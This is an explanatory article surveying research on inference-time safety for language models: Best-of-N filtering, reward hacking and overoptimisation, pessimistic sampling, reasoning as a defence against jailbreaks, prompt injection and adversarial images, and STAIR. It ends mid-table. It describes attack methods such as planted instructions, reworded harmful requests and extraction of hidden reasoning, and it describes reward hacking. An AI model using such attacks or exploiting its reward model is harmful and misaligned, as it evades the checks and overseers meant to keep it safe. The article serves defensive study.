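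Wachi and colleagues repeated the Beaver test with another filter, ShieldGemma. Going from 1 sample to 256 raised the unsafe rate from 12.1% to 14.8%, a small change given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, but the mechanism was the same. Cases without a safe answer fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while cases in which an unsafe answer outscored safe ones rose from zero to 13.8%. These rates understate the change users would see because they leave out requests for which the filter rejected every answer, and those fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. With those requests included, the share that drew an unsafe answer rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

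All these figures depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes. Some of the 9.1% at one sample may be harmless answers on which the two classifiers disagreed. But grading with an imperfect separate classifier is better than grading without one. Ji and colleagues graded answers with the same cost model that had filtered them, so their Best-of-200 results could not have revealed safety hacking.

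### The older problem with rewards

Even without a filter, ranking can go wrong because the reward model is only a proxy for answer quality. Reward overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when raising the learned score further makes answers worse. It affects training as well as sampling, so training the objective into the weights does not avoid it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons, and the researchers then optimised language models against the smaller ones, by Best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the gold score at first and later lowered it. With *d* as the square root of the divergence from the original policy, the curves were close to

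$$R_{\text{BoN}}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both must be fitted separately for each method. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for Best-of-N. The gold score peaks at *d* = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. The gain falls to zero at *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million samples because the divergence of Best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula from tests with up to 1,000 samples, then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

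Nothing similar slows the divergence in reinforcement learning, because each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Penalising it, as most developers do, had the same effect as stopping earlier and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Larger reward models reduced the later fall in gold score.

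Overoptimisation, like a badly set λ, is easier to correct in sampling than in trained weights, because a developer only has to lower N. The experiment is simpler than real life because it treats the gold model's scores as correct. Human judges make mistakes, which a policy could learn to exploit.

Random error alone can't explain why the gold score falls. If the learned score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking higher scores still picks better answers on average. When quality and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are better may give its top scores to answers that are far too long. Similarly, in the simulation of safety hacking, errors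 did harm when they were larger on unsafe answers than on safe ones, but not when they were equal.

### Finding the number of samples at which to stop

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that as N grows, the average true reward of Best-of-N must keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem allows for reward models that never cause it.

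A small example shows why drawing more samples can first help and then hurt. Suppose answers between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the learned score are good. Answers below that range are bad, and so are the top 5%, which exploit the reward model. Best-of-N returns a good answer if its highest-scoring sample falls in the good range, which happens with probability 0.95^N − 0.5^N.

| N | Chance of a good answer |
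|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

The first few samples avoid the poor answers in the bottom half, and later ones mostly find the faulty top 5%.

Because there is at most one peak, a simple numerical search can find it. HedgeTune, proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, does this using answers whose learned and true rewards are both known. It can tune N, or it can tune a softer rule that picks among the samples with probability proportional to exp(λ*r*), where λ sets how strongly the choice depends on the learned reward *r*. The pick is uniformly random when λ is zero, and the rule becomes ordinary Best-of-N when λ is very large. In one test, the learned score was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, but with about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft rule still achieved roughly 10% more true reward than Best-of-N.

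The need for true rewards is a bigger obstacle for safety than for general quality. With 100 samples, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores about 63% of the time. A calibration set of 1,000 answers has only ten in that range, too few to reveal a harm that occurs in 1% of such answers. Tuning N on ordinary prompts also gives no assurance about prompts an attacker chooses.

Better reward models raise the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons *M* used to train the reward model and the divergence *K* from the reference policy:

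$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Beyond a divergence of about log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, further optimisation adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. Since the divergence of Best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to *M*. The gain grows much more slowly, rising by about 22% when *M* goes from 10,000 to a million and the divergence is allowed to grow too. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, both for Best-of-N and for reweighting the policy. It describes average reward, so developers can't use it to determine how many samples are safe.

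### Sampling that stays close to the policy

Instead of looking for the right N, a system can change how it chooses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the true reward of Best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{C^{*}}{N}+\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

*C*\* is larger when the original policy rarely gives the answers that the comparison policy prefers. ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original policy's answers. As N grows, the first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because Best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely. If the reward model is badly wrong about that answer, the average squared error can also grow N times. With a *C*\* of 10 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 0.20 at 100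 samples and 0.33 at 1,000.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much more likely any answer can become. It gives each answer a weight

$$w(y)=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\mu}{\beta}\Big)$$

and chooses the cutoff μ so that the average weight is 1. An answer with a weight of 3 becomes three times as likely as under the original policy. Weights rise in a straight line with the reward, whereas the reweighted policy that Safe RLHF and LARA aim for multiplies probabilities by an exponential. A larger β keeps the result closer to the original policy. For a fixed β, the bound on the shortfall no longer grows with N.

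Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on school mathematics problems, using 8,192 samples from a small model, Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers, while pessimistic sampling raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic sampling by 12.4%. Improving the reward model therefore helped far more than changing the rule. The comparison used the best β for each task, which a developer would have to find first.

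### What pessimism does for a contaminated pool

Wachi and colleagues apply the same weights to the answers that pass the filter. They also cap the rewards, so that no single score can dominate. Suppose that 2% of accepted answers are unsafe and have a reward of 3, and the other 98% are safe and have a reward of 1. Best-of-N returns an unsafe answer whenever the pool contains one. With weighted sampling from a large pool, the result depends on β:

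| β | Weight of each safe answer | Weight of each unsafe answer | Unsafe answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.996 | 1.196 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 20.6 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

At a β of 10, the system almost ignores the reward, and at 0.01 it behaves like Best-of-N.

The general guarantee uses the contamination κ, which is the unsafe share of accepted answers, and a measure of concentration *C*, which is the average squared weight. *C* equals 1 if the system samples accepted answers without reweighting them, and it grows as the system favours some over others. For any selection rule,

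$$\big|\,\mathbb{P}[\text{unsafe answer returned}]-\kappa\,\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

With the weights above, *C* is at most 1 plus the range of the capped rewards divided by β. In the example, the range is 2, so a β of 1 guarantees that the system returns an unsafe answer at most 22% of the time. The actual rate is 5.9%, but the guarantee holds for any rewards in that range and doesn't get worse with more samples. In the earlier simulation, a β of 1 kept the unsafe rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample size, with an average true reward near 0.79. With a β of 0.02, the unsafe rate rose to 15% at 8,192 samples.

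Sampling close to the accepted answers doesn't remove the unsafe ones among them, so even with *C* at 1, the system returns an unsafe answer with probability κ. If a jailbreak makes 90% of the policy's answers unsafe, the filter described earlier leaves κ at 31%, and even the most cautious sampling returns an unsafe answer that often. Reducing κ requires a better filter or a policy that proposes fewer unsafe answers, and training is the usual way to get such a policy.

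The bound also limits how much a good ranking can help. With Skywork and 256 samples, pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for Best-of-N. Pessimism protects against a reward model that makes dangerous errors among its highest-scoring answers, but it reduces safety when the reward model ranks safe answers higher. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes a related argument about rewards in general, that the shape of the reward distribution's upper tail should determine how aggressively a system selects high-scoring answers.

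Another approach penalises individual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that keeping the whole distribution close to the original treats good unusual answers the same as bad ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably atypical, and the system subtracts the prediction error from the answer's reward. On school mathematics, plain Best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

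On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with plain Best-of-N, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty added. Ranking by the penalty alone, without the reward, did best and ended at 22.1%. The reward model evidently hurt accuracy on those tasks, and the penalty only partly made up for it. Yu and colleagues tested correctness, not safety. The gains may not carry over to safety, because an unsafe answer that gets past a filter need not look unusual.

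### Searches outside the theory

The bounds on safety hacking assume that the system draws N complete answers independently, filters them once and then ranks them. An agent's plans fit this description if the system samples each plan as a whole from a fixed policy. Beam search, Monte Carlo tree search and agents that choose each step after seeing the last result do not fit it, because earlier scores affect which candidates they generate next. The bounds therefore cover Ji and colleagues' Best-of-200 but not InferenceGuard's own search or SAFFRON-1.

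Wachi and colleagues suggest, but have not shown, that such searches may amplify a filter's errors more because they repeatedly steer towards high scores. If the start of an answer gets a mistakenly high score, a beam search will spend its next samples extending it, much as KataGo kept returning to moves that its network overrated. But a search that checks every step also gives the filter more chances to catch an unsafe answer before it is complete. Which effect is larger probably depends, as it did with Beaver and Skywork, on how the particular models rank the answers that the filter should have rejected.

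## Longer reasoning as a defence, and what it needs from training

The searches described so far generate several candidates and use another model to choose among them. A reasoning model can instead spend the extra compute on a single answer, working through the request in a chain of thought before it replies. No separate filter or cost model has to run, because the policy itself decides whether the request breaks a rule. This doesn't necessarily save compute, since writing a chain of 16,000 tokens takes at least as much as writing 53 answers of 300 tokens. Because the same weights do the reasoning and the answering, one flaw can affect both, much as flaws in KataGo's network affected its search.

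### Teaching a model the written rules

Ordinary safety training shows a model examples of good and bad answers, and the model has to infer the rules from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of the rules. It starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data, and it has two stages:

1. Developers add the relevant part of a written safety specification to each training prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought and an answer that refer to it. A reward model with access to the specification filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
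2. Reinforcement learning improves the model's use of its chain of thought, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

The rules are then in the weights, but the model applies them when it runs. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends an encoded request for help hiding from the police. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless prompts. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specification.

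Learning safety rules doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, it often gave safe answers to the same prompt on most other attempts. The activations behind the unsafe answers also resembled those of the model before this training.

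Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers and picked the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test, compared with taking a single answer. The method still worked after reinforcement learning, but it lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge. Picking the answer the model was most certain of instead made attacks succeed more often. Llama Guard both filtered the training examples and judged the results, so an independent judge might find smaller gains.

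### More thinking time for o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. They varied the reasoning effort they requested from o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models against the attacks and, except in the image tests, did not warn them about attacks.

Most of the tasks had unambiguous rules. In one group, the model was given a mathematics problem and instructed to ignore a marked passage in the prompt. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model revised the attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given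 strength, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when a web page contained instructions meant to hijack a browsing agent.

The attacker's success rate sometimes rose with slightly more reasoning before falling with further reasoning. It rose at first because a model that reasoned very little sometimes failed to carry out the attacker's instructions, such as multiplying the answer by seven.

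Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, and Zaremba and colleagues then tried those prompts at the other levels:

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
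| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level doubled the work needed for a successful attack, but about 23 attempts is not much of an obstacle to a determined person. The prompts also transferred almost as well to level 5 as to level 3.

### Where longer reasoning did not help

Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped little when an attacking model could freely reword harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the sign of harmful intent and asking for general information that was still relevant to the original request. The grader counted a useful reply as a success for the attacker even though it might not have broken o1's own rules, and longer reasoning won't make a model refuse what its rules permit.

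By contrast, longer reasoning made the models substantially more robust to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. This suggests that reasoning helps a model recognize disguised harmful requests but doesn't settle which information should count as harmful.

Attacks that don't rely on ordinary text were also harder to stop. An attacker with access to the weights can directly adjust the numbers that represent part of the input. Longer reasoning helped against this in almost every task, but a large enough attack still succeeded nearly every time. The image tests used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures with small pixel changes designed to make models misidentify them. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate against o1 fell only from 46% to 39%, a difference of about 14 pictures, at the highest level of reasoning shown.

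Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini easier to attack by making it reason less, though it worked less well on o1-preview. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning was also a bad sign. At all but the lowest requested level of reasoning, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of chains than in chains of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. The attack might also cause both the long chain and the failure, in which case the length itself would do no harm.

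### When the attacker can read the reasoning

These experiments counted only the model's final answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also examined the chain of thought. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and controlled the length of the reasoning with budget forcing. This method adds the word "Wait" to keep a model going if it tries to stop early, and makes it give a final answer when the budget runs out.

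The table shows typical results as the budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Higher percentages mean better resistance. In the last column, an attack also counts as successful if the harmful content appears only in the reasoning.

| Task | Final answer only | Reasoning exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions planted in a document | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
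| Keep a secret contained in the prompt | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Refuse harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed around 70% | Models fell by 20–40% |

The final-answer results agree with those for o1, including the lack of improvement on harmful requests. To explain the decline in the last column, Wu and colleagues use a probability argument. Suppose that each new token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that a chain of *L* tokens reveals something harmful is then at least

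$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000. For the same reason, Best-of-N became more likely to select an unsafe response as it drew more samples.

The argument's weaker conclusion, that a chain is at least as likely to contain harmful content as its own first half, needs no assumption about *p*. The stronger conclusion, that this likelihood rises towards certainty, holds only if the risk per token never falls below some fixed level above zero. A model might settle on a refusal and become steadily safer as it continues. If the risk were 1% in the first thousand tokens and halved in each later thousand, the total risk would never exceed 2%. The large declines that Wu and colleagues measured show that the risk did not fade that quickly in their models.

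How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that a planted instruction does little harm if it appears in the reasoning but doesn't affect the final answer. But a password or a set of dangerous instructions has leaked as soon as an attacker can read it in the reasoning.

Companies can hide the reasoning, but this protection is incomplete. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write calls to outside software in their chains of thought. Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe call with a budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% with 8,000. A safety check on such an agent has to cover each action,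 because harm can occur before the final answer.

### The hypothesis that robustness must come first

McDonald and colleagues propose an explanation for why reasoning helped o1 so much with text and so little with images. A rule such as "ignore small distortions" is useful only if the model can still make out the picture and follow instructions about it. They therefore predict that extra compute at run time gives more protection when the training data better represent the components of the attacked input. Adversarial training can provide such data by including attacked images.

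One of their examples uses an adversarially altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Three vision-language models described it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to name the subject from each description alone. A model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. The most robust model described a black bird that might be a duck. Claude was wrong after brief reasoning but answered "American coot" after longer reasoning. Across the full image set, longer reasoning did not help Claude when it relied on the first model's descriptions.

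Of the three models, LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training and averaged 1.0 on four tests with attacked images. FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had a little, applied only to its vision encoder, which turns pixels into numbers for the language model, and it averaged 20.1. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had much more, both when its encoder first learned from images and when the whole model learned to follow instructions, and it averaged 61.5.

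#### An explicit instruction

McDonald and colleagues first tested whether an explicit safety specification helped. They showed each model a picture containing an abusive sentence, and an attacker who knew the model's weights adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat it. The specification told the model to describe only the non-text parts of the picture. The table gives the attacker's loss after about 300 adjustments. A higher loss means the model was less likely to write the sentence.

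| Model | Initial robustness | Without specification | With specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Low | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Medium | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | High | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The specification helped only the most robust model, as the hypothesis predicts. But the researchers had started each answer with a correct description of the picture, so the model could obey the specification by stopping there. Without that opening, the specification gave none of the models any protection. With random words as the opening, the specification raised the most robust model's loss only from 11.3 to 12.3. The result shows that a robust model can benefit from a specification in favourable conditions, but not that the specification would protect it in ordinary use.

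#### Repeating the instruction

In a second experiment, McDonald and colleagues asked the model about the shape, colour or texture of an object in a picture. The added instruction told the model to trust a written description, which gave the correct answer, over the picture. They repeated the description up to five times as a crude way of using more compute. They then counted the adjustments the attacker needed, averaged over 12 combinations of picture and question. For these results, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64 on a scale of 255.

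| Model | No instruction | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained the most, even in proportion to its starting point. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 16, the figure for FARE-LLaVA rose from 18.8 to 27.2, while LLaVA still gained little. This also fits the hypothesis, because smaller changes leave the picture closer to the images FARE-LLaVA was trained on. However, about two-thirds of Delta2-LLaVA's gain in the table came from stating the description once, so most of the benefit came from the information in the prompt. Repeating a sentence is also a poor proxy for reasoning.

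#### Reasoning about attacked images

The models did reason in a third experiment, which used the 200 Attack-Bard pictures again. The table shows the percentage of them each model identified correctly with and without a chain of thought.

| Model | Attacked, without reasoning | Attacked, with reasoning | Gain on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 38.0% | 44.5% | 12.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 points |
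| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 73.0% | 10.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 27.0% | 27.5% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 13.0% | 18.0% | 10.5 points |

The last two models chose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracy isn't comparable with the others'. Even so, their small gains suggest that a larger model doesn't make up for a lack of adversarial training.

McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly on attacked pictures, but this depends on their strict 1% significance threshold. LLaVA-v1.5 improved by 13 pictures, which would have been significant at the more common 5% threshold, and FARE-LLaVA improved by 19. These gains are too close to show that FARE-LLaVA benefits from reasoning and LLaVA-v1.5 doesn't.

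#### Making the vision encoder robust first

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues forced it to use set amounts of reasoning, up to thousands of tokens per picture, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Longer reasoning made the original model only a little more robust, but the gain was significant after light adversarial training of the vision encoder alone. The reasoning part of the model didn't change, so the difference must come from what the encoder passed to it.

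Even here, models that started out more robust did not always benefit more from longer reasoning. Some versions of the encoder, trained on smaller pixel changes, did better on attacked pictures when the model hardly reasoned, but they gained less from longer reasoning and did worse on clean pictures. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible gain. If so, longer reasoning helps most at an intermediate level of initial robustness, where the model can make sense of the attacked input but still makes mistakes that more reasoning can correct.

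### How far the hypothesis extends to text

The hypothesis could also explain o1's success with text. Language models are trained on vast amounts of text, including many instructions, so even a hostile passage consists mostly of familiar parts. But nobody has an independent measure of how well a model's training data cover the components of an attack, so the hypothesis can explain almost any result with text after the fact. It also doesn't explain why longer reasoning didn't help with reworded harmful requests, whose words and topics are just as familiar.

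Zaremba and colleagues give a more specific list of requirements. A safety specification must exist, and the model must know it, be able to separate instructions from other text, and be able to apply the specification to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last requirement. Together with the image experiments, this supports a narrower claim than the general hypothesis: longer reasoning can't restore information that the encoder has lost or supply a rule that the model doesn't know.

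Tests with text attackers that adapt to their target also show how much robustness depends on training. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each of several open reasoning models. The defence, consistency training, teaches a model to process a disguised request much as it would process the plain version. The last column gives results for new attackers trained against the defended models.

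| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker, after consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 94% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% | 100% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 74% | 88% | 33% |

The ability to reason gave these models almost no protection against an attacker trained to beat them. The fixed attacks were especially misleading for GPT-OSS-20B, which had looked fairly safe against them. These results don't compare different lengths of reasoning, so they can't show whether the trained models would also benefit more from thinking longer. Attack success rates also don't measure whether a defended model refuses harmless requests.

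### Thinking switched on and off in current models

Research on newer commercial models also finds that reasoning offers only partial protection. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most held up significantly better than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) tested jailbreaks that target the reasoning process, and some succeeded every time against unprotected models. Added safeguards, including a consistency check on the reasoning, cut the success rate to 15% or less on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

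Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 provides a more direct comparison, in which the same model faces the same attacks with thinking on and off. The attacks are prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads during a task. On one benchmark, thinking made the model more vulnerable: attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with thinking and 14.8% without it. Thinking had helped earlier Claude models on that benchmark, and Anthropic did not see the same reversal in its other tests of Opus 4.6.

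Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for three newer models. These are the shares of individual attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards:

| Model | Task | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | Coding | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% |
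| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.54% | 0.39% |

Thinking helped clearly in two of the six rows and made little difference in the other four. For Opus 5 on computer use, the two rates correspond to about 15 and 11 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in a single scenario.

Switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced attack success far more than turning thinking on. Some of the improvement in coding may come from the test itself, because the attacker had trained against earlier models. The comparison also doesn't show which changes between the two models caused the reduction.

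The results do count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a more robust model always gains more from reasoning. In coding, thinking cut Opus 4.8's attack success rate by 60%, while the much more robust Opus 5 gained nothing measurable. Like some of the adversarially trained vision encoders, Opus 5 may have left little for reasoning to correct. Separate probes that inspect incoming material for planted instructions still lowered Opus 5's attack success rate in coding to 0.18%, both with thinking and without it.

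## Training a model on the results of safe search

A developer can run a search before release, train the policy on what the search finds, and then deploy the policy without search. ConstrainedZero used this approach in simulated worlds, and its trained policy was almost as safe without search as with it. Researchers have since tried the approach with language models and household robots. Other researchers train a model specifically for use with a search that keeps running after release.

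### How STAIR turns search into training data

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, used tree search to teach chat models to reason about risks before answering. Their method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites answers to about 20,000 prompts, half of them harmful, as a series of titled reasoning steps with a final answer. For harmful prompts, the final answer is a short refusal. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the policy the format.
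2. The policy runs MCTS on at least 10,000 prompts. Each node is one reasoning step, with up to four possible next steps. The search runs 200 trials per prompt, and each trial continues to a final answer.
3. The same policy rates each final answer for safety and helpfulness. The search combines the ratings into one score and adds it to the average of every step that led there.
4. The developers pair up steps that follow the same opening but have clearly different averages. Training makes the better step more likely and the worse one less likely.
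5. The improved policy repeats steps 2 to 4, for three rounds in all. The last two rounds include jailbreak prompts.
6. Pairs of partial answers from the trees train a process reward model, which scores unfinished answers. Best-of-N or beam search can then use it at run time.

With *S* as the safety rating and *H* as the helpfulness rating, both between −1 and 1, the combined score is

$$R=S\cdot H+2S=S\,(H+2)$$

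Since *H* + 2 is always positive, safe answers always score above zero and unsafe ones below it. The policy only rates an answer as safe or unsafe, so *S* is either 1 or −1:

| Final answer | *S* | *H* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but unhelpful, such as a bare refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and vague | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. If every answer to a prompt is safe, the search ranks them by helpfulness.

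Safety has this priority only among finished answers, because a step's value in the tree is the average score of the answers it leads to. Suppose one step leads to a safe, helpful answer 80% of the time and to a detailed, unsafe one 20% of the time. Its average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. A step that always leads to a bare refusal averages 1, so training can favour the riskier step. Pairs from later in the tree can still train the policy to avoid the unsafe ending.

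The training loss for a pair of steps is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^{+}\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^{+}\mid x,s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z^{-}\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^{-}\mid x,s)}\right)$$

*z*⁺ is the better step, *z*⁻ the worse one, *s* the reasoning before them and π_ref the policy at the start of the round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When β is 0.4, doubling the probability of the better step and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.45. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO) applied to single steps instead of whole answers.

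### How much of the gain moved into the weights

The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Resistance is the average score against two kinds of jailbreak, where 1 means the model gave no harmful help. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's on ordinary requests.

| Version | Jailbreak resistance | Preferred to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.405 | 25.6% |
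| After learning the format | 0.654 | 31.2% |
| After one round of search and training | 0.696 | 34.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.797 | 36.2% |
| After three rounds | 0.880 | 38.7% |
| After three rounds, with beam search | 0.939 | over 3 points higher |

Training accounts for 89% of the total gain in resistance, but more than half of that came from the examples that GPT-4o wrote, before any tree search. The three rounds of search and training contributed 42% of the total gain, and beam search at run time contributed the other 11%. Beam search still roughly halved the remaining shortfall, from 0.120 to 0.061.

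Zhang and colleagues ran these searches only with the final policy, so the results don't show whether search could have brought the earlier model to the same level without the three rounds of training.

Resistance depended heavily on repeating the search with an improved policy. When Zhang and colleagues used all the prompts in a single round, resistance reached only 0.734. Training three times as long on the first round's data gave 0.675, less than the 0.696 from training on it once. Training on pairs of single steps also worked better than training on pairs of whole answers, which gave 0.666 after one round. The preferred answer in a pair can contain poor steps, and training on the whole answer makes those steps more likely too.

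### Teaching a model to predict a warning tag

STAIR trains its scoring model after the policy. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the score into the language model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It marks harmful passages as potentially unsafe by inserting a special token at random positions, with the insertions amounting to 5% of each passage's length. The model learns to predict this token like any other, so the probability it gives the token serves as an estimate of danger.

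Safe Beam Search uses this estimate at run time. It extends each partial answer with several possible next tokens and checks how probable the tag is after each one. It discards the half where the tag is most probable and keeps the most likely continuations among the rest. This needs no separate filter, but the model has to predict one token further for every candidate.

The rule compares candidates with one another, not with a fixed safety standard. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 1%, 2%, 30% and 60%, the search drops the two dangerous ones. If the probabilities are 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, it keeps the candidates at 40% and 50%. If all four are below 1%, it still drops two.

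Maini and colleagues tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They also rewrote harmful web text to explain its risks, and added refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data. All the models then received ordinary safety training, after which attacks on any of them rarely worked. The differences appeared once Maini and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics:

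| Training | Attack success rate |
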